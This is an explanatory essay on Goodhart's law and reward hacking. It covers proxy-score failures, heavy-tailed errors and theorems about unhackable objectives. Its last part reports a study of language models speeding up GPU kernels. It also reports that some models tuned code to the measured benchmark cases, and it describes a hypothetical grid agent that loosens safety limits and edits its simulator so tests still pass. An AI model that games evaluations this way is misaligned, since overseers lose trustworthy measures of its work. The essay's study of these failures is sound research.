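Closing the gap between score and goal can take most of the effort. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve on an open problem in geometry. Mathematicians have a procedure for removing sharp points from shapes defined by equations, one step at a time. To prove that the procedure always finishes, they look for a *ranking function*, a formula whose value keeps falling as the procedure runs but cannot fall for ever. They have one for ordinary arithmetic, but in arithmetic where numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock, nobody has found one for shapes of four or more dimensions.

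Bérczi's goal was a formula that works for every shape of a certain kind. The score counted how often a formula broke the rules on a list of test shapes, in a simplified simulation of the procedure. At first, the value had to fall at every step. This was too strict, because in wrap-round arithmetic even sensible measures stall or rise for a while, and the search discarded every formula whose value did so. Bérczi then required only that the best value so far improve at least once every five steps.

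Some early formulas scored well by tracking time instead of the state of the shape, using quantities in the simulator's data that grow as the procedure runs. Other formulas did not account for clear signs of progress, so Bérczi added penalties for that. The first list of test shapes was too varied, and the best formula handled only 14 of them. The most time-consuming work over about eleven runs was revising the score, the tests and the input data until they matched the mathematical aim.

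On a narrower list of 71 shapes, AlphaEvolve then found formulas with no violations. One of them rounded its values to whole numbers, which a proof would require, but the language model GPT-5.2 Pro found a shape outside the list where the formula failed. Bérczi added that shape to a longer list, and AlphaEvolve found a new formula that passed all 100 cases. The new formula is conjectured to work for every shape of the intended kind, but there are infinitely many of them, so a perfect score on a finite list doesn't prove it.

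### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at a given income and interest rate. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the relationship looked stable, and that the Bank used it to argue for lifting direct limits on lending. If demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could control the quantity of money by setting rates.

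The Bank lifted the limits in 1971, and banks began to compete for large deposits by paying more interest. Some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. In 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money, which includes interest-paying deposits, grew far faster than the relationship predicted. A narrower measure kept to its old pattern. Critics blamed lax policy for the rapid growth, while Goodhart attributes much of it to the new rules. Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries, almost always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch.

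Goodhart turned this into a joke in a footnote to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He gave the name "Goodhart's Law" to the idea that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an encyclopaedia entry reposted by a central-banking blog, he explains that the remark rested on a few observations and no deeper theory. People subject to a target usually have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities, who want to report success, may also change their own behaviour or ignore signs of manipulation.

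The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. According to Campbell's law, the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a teaching scheme that paid contractors for their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to the test, which made the scores less informative and the teaching worse.

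The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For instance, once everyone expects an upper second-class degree, the degree distinguishes less well between students. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her version is broader than Goodhart's and, taken literally, too strong. When Google made simulated data-centre capacity a target, for example, measurements of the real data centres confirmed the gain.

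### Four mechanisms

None of these versions explains how the link between score and goal breaks. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, proposed four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets them out more formally. Several of them often operate at once. In the paper's basic model, someone has a goal G but can see only a score M, and accepts every candidate whose score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly the search selects for a high score.

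**Regressional.** The score is the goal plus random error, so selecting for the score also selects for the error. Suppose a search times 1,000 programs once each on a busy computer. The program with the shortest time is probably fast, but it probably also ran when the computer was less busy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

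In the **extremal** case, selection pushes candidates into a range where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. One cause is a formula that is too simple. Suppose a program handles requests in batches, and tests on batches of up to 50 suggest that a batch of n requests takes 100 + n milliseconds. Bigger batches are always more efficient under that formula, so a search will choose the largest size allowed, say 10,000, with a predicted rate of 990 requests a second. But suppose the true time is 100 + n + 0.001n². The extra term adds less than 2% to the time for a batch of 50, which is easy to miss, but it makes a batch of 10,000 take 110 seconds instead of 10. The true rate is then 91 requests a second, the same as for batches of 10. Batches of about 316 would have handled 613 a second.

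The other cause is a change in the underlying process. In matrix multiplication, larger tiles need fewer memory accesses, which saves time as long as the tiles fit in the cache. Once they don't, the processor keeps fetching the same data from main memory, and the number of accesses no longer predicts the running time well.

In the **causal** case, someone acts on a relationship between score and goal, and the action breaks that relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind. Similarly, a navigation app may correctly predict that a side road is five minutes quicker, but if it sends thousands of drivers there, the road fills up.

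In a simpler case, the optimiser changes the score directly. Suppose that programs with many automated tests have fewer faults, because careful programmers write both more tests and better code. Choosing an existing program with many tests is then a sensible way to get a reliable one. But adding hundreds of trivial tests to a bad program increases the number of tests without fixing its faults.

In the **adversarial** case, other people with their own goals respond to the score. Suppose a search engine ranks pages partly by how many other sites link to them. At first, heavily linked pages carry no more advertising than others. Once advertisers learn how the ranking works, they buy space on those pages, so the ranking favours pages with adverts as well as useful ones, even if the advertisers haven't faked any links.

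Rewards can produce a response other than the one intended, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. Similarly, a programmer paid for each fault repaired might plant faults to repair.

A search program can exploit a weak evaluator even when there is no adversary, because it keeps whatever scores well. The case of the nearly parallel cylinders is better described as extremal, because the distance calculation was reliable for ordinary arrangements and failed only for unusual ones.

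### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional effect is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose each candidate's goal value G and the error N in its score are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is S = G + N. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41.

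The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The highest of 1,000 scores therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since G and N have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, each contributes half of any given score on average:

E[G | S] = S/2.

The winner's expected goal value is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is luck. The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates.

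| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average goal value | Average goal value of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Under this model, searching a million candidates still gives a better result, measured by the goal, than searching a thousand, although the score exaggerates the gain and the chosen candidate falls further short of the best one. Deliberately choosing a candidate with a lower score would not help. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. With other kinds of error, or when another of the four mechanisms is at work, further selection can make the result worse.

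The share of luck depends on how noisy the score is. If the error has variance v and the goal has variance 1, a candidate with score S has an expected goal value of S/(1 + v). More noise raises the top score on average but lowers the expected goal value of the candidate that gets it. With an error whose standard deviation is 2, the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 7.2, but the candidate with that score has an expected goal value of only about 1.4.

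The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment the *optimizer's curse*. It occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high. Suppose three projects are each worth nothing, and the estimates of their value have independent standard normal errors. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

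Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian statistics, which pulls it back towards the value expected beforehand. In the example of 1,000 candidates, this halves every score. The same candidate still wins, but its expected goal value is now 2.3 instead of 4.6. If some scores are noisier than others, the adjustment can change the winner. A candidate that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected goal value of 2. A candidate that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 is a better choice, because its expected goal value is 2.4.

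Scoring the winner again on a held-out test also removes the bias, provided the second test's error is independent of the first's. In the main example, the second score would average 2.3.

### Disputes over the categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's original proposal, argues that the regressional effect isn't an example of Goodhart's law. If a higher score still means a better candidate on average, the score was an imperfect measure before anyone optimised it and is no worse afterwards. The response suggests reserving the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

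The calculation above mostly supports the objection. The best estimate of the goal is half the score whether the score is 1 or 7, so the relationship a forecaster would use still holds at high scores. But the correlation between score and goal falls from 0.71 in the whole population to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because those candidates' scores are close together while their errors still vary widely. A score can therefore separate strong candidates from weak ones well but rank the strong ones poorly. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

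The same response objects that the adversarial category is too broad. It would separate rewards whose highest value is in the wrong place from rewards that only push in the wrong direction along the way. Its example of the second is a program learning to cross a room. Penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach, so the program learned to leave the room at once, which ended the exercise with a score of zero. The response also asks whether falsifying the information behind a score, as executives do when they inflate reported earnings, should be a separate category.

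In a reply, Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also argued that every failure involving several parties is a kind that could happen to a single party, but is caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes who breaks the link between score and goal, while the other three terms describe how it breaks. For example, the programmer who plants faults manipulates the score directly, as does someone who adds trivial tests to a bad program.

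## When does more optimisation make the real outcome worse?

When a search pushes a proxy higher, the goal can keep improving, stop improving, or improve for a while and then decline. In the earlier example with independent bell-curve errors, it kept improving. Researchers call improvement followed by decline *overoptimisation*. It is easy to miss because the early gains are real and the proxy score keeps rising after the goal starts to decline.

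Whether more optimisation makes the real outcome worse depends mainly on whether raising the proxy uses up something the proxy doesn't measure, and on how often the score is wildly wrong.

### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that optimises a proxy covering only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level.

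Their example is a service that recommends posts or videos. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each gets a number, and the designer's *utility* is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that none of the numbers can fall below zero and that the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

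| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every step, but utility peaks at 20 and ends below where it started. This happens because the budget depends on the squares of the attributes, so raising an attribute from 7 uses about seven times as much of it as raising one from 1 by the same small amount. At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough budget for a large gain in revenue. When both are at 5, the trade is even, and beyond that the loss in diversity is larger than the gain in revenue. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.14, while diversity and well-being together lose 2.

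Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If diversity were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, such an ending need not be bad. If the service had started with every attribute at 1, using only 4 of its budget of 100, reaching the same final state would have raised utility from 4 to 14.1. The floor at zero also limits the damage, since utility can't fall below 14.1 once the proxy is at its maximum.

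Their second theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can cause unlimited loss. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a *compact* set, which means that a change that goes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy that rises with each attribute it counts will eventually take utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

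For example, suppose that a factory's output is x, that the cleanliness of the river beside it is 100 − x²/20, and that utility is the sum of the two. Utility is 100 with no output, 105 at an output of 10, and 100 again at 20. At 50 it is 25, and at 100 it is −300. If cleanliness can't fall below zero, output can't rise above about 45, where utility is also about 45. Without that limit, utility can fall indefinitely. But if each unit of output lowered cleanliness by one unit, utility would stay at 100, and if it lowered cleanliness by two, utility would fall from the start. A trade-off that is worthwhile at first can lead to unlimited loss only if it gets worse, as it does when each extra unit of output does less good or more harm than the last.

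The model suits systems that already use all of some scarce resource, such as people's attention, better than systems with a lot of slack. The Python program at MIT, for example, could be made thousands of times faster without taking computing power from anything else. The theorem also describes the eventual result of unlimited optimisation, but not when the outcome starts to get worse. It assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot is free to alter the omitted attributes, so revising the proxy or protecting those attributes can prevent the loss.

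### Extreme errors

A proxy that leaves out no particular attribute can still fail because it is sometimes badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as the goal plus a discrepancy. They find that when someone accepts only candidates with very high scores, the effect on the goal depends on how often extreme discrepancies occur.

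A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(X > x) tends to infinity for every t > 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The bell curve is light-tailed. About 2.3% of its values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.003% lie more than four above. A power law is heavy-tailed. If the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, doubling x divides the chance by eight, however large x is.

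The score is the value of the real outcome plus a discrepancy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, one is probably very large and the other ordinary. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, it is usually the very large one.

A small example shows all three outcomes. Suppose half of all candidates succeed (goal value 1) and half fail (goal value 0). Each candidate's score is its goal value plus a positive discrepancy, and a selector accepts every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. The table gives the share of accepted candidates that succeed. Each column heading gives the probability that the discrepancy exceeds x. In the last column, successes have the same discrepancy distribution as in the previous column, but failures have a heavier-tailed one.

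| Threshold | e^(−x²) | e^(−2x) | 1/(1 + x)³ | 1/(1 + x)³ for successes, 1/(1 + x)² for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 89% | 80% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 77% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 88% | 63% | 22% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 88% | 57% | 11% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 88% | 51% | 1% |

A success passes a threshold of 2 if its discrepancy is above 1, and a failure passes if its discrepancy is above 2. In the third column of percentages, the chances of passing are 1/8 for a success and 1/27 for a failure, so 77% of the accepted candidates are successes. At a threshold of 10, the chances are 1/1,000 and 1/1,331. Almost every candidate that passes has an extreme discrepancy, and the extra point for succeeding makes little difference.

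El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average goal levels off with exponential discrepancies, while with power-law discrepancies it rises and then falls back to its level without selection. Kwa and colleagues prove more general versions. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to its level without selection as the threshold rises. If the discrepancy's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit.

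### Benign, weak and strong forms

Researchers classify cases by the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates. In the *benign* form of Goodhart's law, a higher score remains a useful sign of a better candidate. In the *weak* form, the correlation falls to zero, and in the *strong* form it becomes negative.

These names don't match the three outcomes exactly. Bell-curve errors give a very weak form, because the correlation fades to zero extremely slowly and the average goal value keeps rising meanwhile.

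Among candidates that pass a threshold, the score and the goal can be negatively correlated even though the score contains the goal. With a threshold of 10 in the third column, the successes that pass have an average score of 15 and the failures 15.5. The failures needed larger errors to pass, and with a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it.

Heavy tails can also be harmless. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws but the goal's tail is heavier, the highest scores belong mostly to candidates that are exceptional on the goal itself. If the discrepancy's tail is heavier, the harm may not appear until selection is extreme. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the strong form appeared only when selection reached roughly the top one in four million.

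They also offer a rough limit on safe selection. Let ρ be the correlation between score and goal among all candidates. If the discrepancy between score and goal follows a power law and the goal has an upper limit, choosing a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive. That fraction is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. For a bell-curve discrepancy, their formula gives a limit of about one in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. So even a very high correlation in ordinary use is a poor guide to how selective it is safe to be.

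### When bad candidates have bigger errors

In the first three columns of the table, the share of successes never falls below 50% after selection. This holds whenever the discrepancy is independent of the goal, because a higher goal value can then only make a threshold easier to pass. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online essay on the same kind of model, explains that under independence, the most that can be lost is everything selection had gained.

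Without the independence assumption, the share falls to 1% (last column). El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. For every value of the goal, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance, but its tails are heavier for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

This kind of dependence could arise in a search for faster programs, because interfering with the timer can produce any measured speed, including speeds that no program could reach while doing its work.

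Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard bell curve. Candidates with a goal value between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. At very high thresholds, almost every accepted candidate has a goal value in that middle range and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say that the average goal value of accepted candidates tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because candidates near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to pass. In either case the average stays limited, whereas it would grow without limit if all candidates had errors with the same distribution.

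*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) discusses these results alongside a 2025 paper by Majka and El-Mhamdi, who study the problem without assuming that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. When both are light-tailed, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect. When the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy heavy-tailed, they give an example in which overoptimisation occurs at a rate inversely proportional to the heaviness of the discrepancy's tail. In the example of the lucky mediocre candidates, the correlation fades to zero with or without dependence, which fits the first finding, but the average goal is very different with dependence than without it.

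El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that algorithms that change their surroundings are especially likely to produce extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal. They simulated a recommender that shows a user a series of items, each represented by a number, and chooses higher or lower numbers depending on the user's replies. The user's stated taste drifts towards whatever the recommender has already shown. The measure used to choose a recommender underestimated this drift because it gave the user's own taste a weight of 50 instead of the true 5.

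Among 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, gave a real satisfaction of only 986, while the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real services. But it does show how one wrong assumption about users can make the highest-scoring version a very bad choice, even when the overall correlation is high.

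### The tails of real scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two publicly available *reward models*, which are programs trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use these scores as rewards when training language models. The researchers scored 30,000 strings of random text with each reward model, then used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores for the language model's passages roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller reward model's scores for random text. It was unclear whether the larger reward model's scores for random text had heavy tails. A direct search for high-scoring strings found nothing above about 2.2, compared with a typical score of 0.3.

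This is modest evidence for light tails. A sample of 16,000 would probably miss errors that occur once in a million passages, but a search that optimises hard may well find them. The test also measured the tail of the score, and the tail of the discrepancy can only be inferred from that.

Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimisation with reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because text that earns an undeserved high score tends to have features that people dislike. They also allow that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested. If the first explanation is right, the independence assumption fails in practice, which weakens the theory's reassuring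 result more than its worrying one.

Maier and colleagues go further and argue for a firm limit on optimisation in general-purpose AI systems. They reason that nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so nobody can work out in advance the tail of the discrepancy or the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. They call the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default" for these systems.

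The first part of the argument is sound about prediction, but people might still be able to notice the decline once it starts. The second part is less secure, because not knowing the tail is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the tail is heavy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying results have been proved only for particular families of distributions. They also argue that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and that the discrepancy can grow through any of them. This shows that large errors are possible, but not how common they are.

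### Proxies that can never mislead

Instead of asking how large the errors are, one can ask for a proxy that is safe however anyone optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π can expect and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

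J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because any choice of rooms that scores higher than another is worth at least as much to the owner.

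A small change in what one room is worth can make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom a higher score (2) than the kitchen alone (1), even though they are worth only 2.5 together.

Even the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, which looks safe, fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its expected true reward is 1.5 and its expected proxy reward is 0.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 but the true reward falls to 1.

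Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a robot may choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. The same is true if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only policies with almost no randomness.

With a finite list of policies, some imperfect proxy is always unhackable. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point they tie, so the proxy does not reverse their order. But this method requires the true reward, which designers usually lack.

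Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if the resulting loss is tiny or no search would ever find it. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and get a low score for it, but that possibility has no practical importance. The theorem therefore shows that guarantees are rare without showing that harm is common. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand for nine tasks. In five of the tasks, optimising the proxies led to reward hacking, meaning a high score with a poor real result.

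### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them. In their model, the agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

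Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe against two baselines. The first is the best performance a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller, for instance, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the performance of a fully capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to what anyone wants. They expect this baseline to be far lower, because such an agent may thoroughly rearrange the world in pursuit of its objective. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

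One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy score rises when there are fewer outages and when its code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would not have made these changes, which raise the score but also make a very large blackout more likely.

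The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's preferences, in bits:

information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. D depends on the safety threshold v and on a number q, which is the value of the lower baseline plus half its standard deviation:

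D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

Roughly, D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The formula divides by p because most outcomes on any list will turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify a great many safe ones.

If v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, of information about preferences. That is a lot, but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying just one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte with v at 0.5, q would need trillions of zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit. The theorem establishes how these quantities are related, but nobody has measured them for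 a real system.

It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning how bad one blackout would be doesn't help predict how bad another would be. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward. The result then depends on the chance of attaining some outcome in a group.

They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The argument depends heavily on this correlation. Suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a billion. If they are all attainable or all unattainable, dividing by p still multiplies the requirement by a billion. If they are attainable independently, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the multiplier is only 1.6.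 Real groups of outcomes presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and where they lie determines whether a safe objective is out of reach or fairly easy to achieve.

The model differs from current systems in two more of its assumptions. Its agent finds the best possible policy for its proxy, whereas real searches try only a tiny share of the possibilities. The agent's objective also never changes, whereas developers often correct a proxy after seeing what it produces. Marklund and colleagues add that developers usually stop training a system before they release it. A released system isn't explicitly maximising its training objective, though it is an open question whether it may behave as if it were.

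The paper also has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts with a harmless mix of policies and is penalised for moving away from it. For any amount of information about the designer's preferences, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than the starting mix at some level of optimisation pressure. The only requirement is that some policies in the mix may turn out better than others. Light pressure then shifts the agent towards policies that score higher on the proxy, without making it seek extreme outcomes.

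The recommender with four attributes shows the same pattern. Pushing its proxy from 2 to 10 raised utility from 16 to 20, and only the push from 10 to 14.1 lowered it. Goldilocks' Law proves that a useful level of pressure exists, but we can't use it to find that level or to predict the size of the benefit, which could be very small with a poor proxy.

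## What happens when AI is told to make code faster?

Optimising running time can go wrong because an evaluator can time only the cases it runs, even though a clock measures the time directly and a test can check that the answers are still right. Researchers have measured how often AI systems speed up code on those cases without achieving a real improvement. Their figures range from a few per cent of attempts to almost three quarters, partly because the researchers count different things.

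### One hidden case per task

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up 22 kernels for an Apple graphics processor. Twelve do cryptographic calculations. The other ten do scientific ones, such as simulating fluids, and come from Gallego's earlier benchmark, *Metal-Sci* (2026). Few such programs exist in Metal, Apple's language for graphics processors, so the models had little to copy.

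Each search started from a simple working kernel. In every round, the model received the task description, the best kernel so far and detailed results for the latest attempt, and wrote one new version. The evaluator checked the new kernel's answers and timed it on three measured cases, such as three grid sizes. For each case, it divided the kernel's speed by the highest speed the hardware could sustain, giving the fractions f₁, f₂ and f₃. The score was their geometric mean,

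S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3),

or zero if any answer was wrong. The new kernel replaced the old one only if it scored higher, so this was hill climbing with a language model choosing each step. Most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds. Gallego then ran the final kernel on one hidden case as a held-out test.

Gallego completed 65 searches. In 53 of them, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured cases. Of those 53 kernels, 37 also brought a gain of at least 5% on the hidden case, and 16 (30%) did not. Of those 16, two gave wrong answers on the hidden case, ten were slower than the original and four ran at about its speed.

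Some speedups stayed large on cases that differed from the measured ones. Opus's kernel for a calculation on elliptic curves was 2.70 times as fast as the original on the measured cases and 2.71 times as fast on a different curve. GPT-5.5's kernel for another cryptographic task was 46 times as fast on the measured cases and 27 times as fast on a hidden case that used a different number system.

### The sumcheck kernel

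Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs. The kernel multiplies matching entries from d tables of numbers and adds up the products, and it does this for d + 1 values of a variable. In all three measured cases, d was 2. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch that runs a short hand-arranged sequence with three multiplications if d is 2, and a general loop otherwise. In its reply, Opus called d = 2 "the benchmark case". The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured cases, but only 0.90 times as fast on the hidden case, where d was 3.

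The task description had forbidden writing values such as d into the code as constants. The kernel did not break this rule, because it reads d when it runs, before choosing a branch.

The branch may be only part of the explanation, because the hidden case changed both d and the prime number at which the task's arithmetic wraps round. When Gallego repeated the search, Opus produced a kernel with no branch on d. It was 5.3 times as fast as the original on the measured cases but again slower on the hidden one, at 0.89 times the original speed. Opus had rewritten multiplication for the measured prime and left the version for the other prime unchanged. Gemini's kernel had the same weakness. GPT-5.5's kernel was 10.1 times as fast as the original on the measured cases and 4.28 times as fast on the hidden one, so it was possible for a kernel to do well on both.

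### A slowdown without a branch

Carry-less multiplication is long multiplication in binary without carrying, so 11 × 11 gives 101 instead of 1001. Apple's graphics processors have no instruction for it, so a kernel has to build it from simpler operations. Opus 4.7 rewrote the routine that does this so that each thread (one of the many parallel strands of the calculation) first fills a table with 16 products of one number, then works through the other number four bits at a time.

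In the measured cases, which used 128-bit numbers, the compiler placed three copies of the routine in each thread's code, and the kernel ran at 2.10 times the original speed. The hidden case used 256-bit numbers and needed 15 copies. The tables spilled out of the registers, the processor's fastest storage, into slower memory. Every answer was correct, but the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

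This code does not check which case it is running, and the 256-bit case does not appear in the reasoning Opus recorded over ten rounds. As with the tiles that outgrow the cache in matrix multiplication, the design worked well over the range that the score covered and badly outside it. Gemini's and GPT-5.5's kernels for the same task were more than four times as fast as the original on the hidden case. When Gallego repeated Opus's search, none of the ten new kernels beat the original even on the measured cases.

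### Types of failure

Gallego sorted the failures into four types and set aside two harmless cases. The speeds in the table are relative to the original kernel.

| Type | Number | Example | Measured cases | Hidden case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Uneven tuning | 9 | Opus, sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| B. Error in untested code | 2 | Gemini, lookup proof | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| C. Hidden case leaked | 4, counted as successes | GPT-5.5, lattice cryptography | 3.92× | 4.08× |
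| D. Overfitting to the measured data | 3 | Gemini, sorting points into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Harmless | 2 | Opus, wave simulation | 1.26× | 1.00× |

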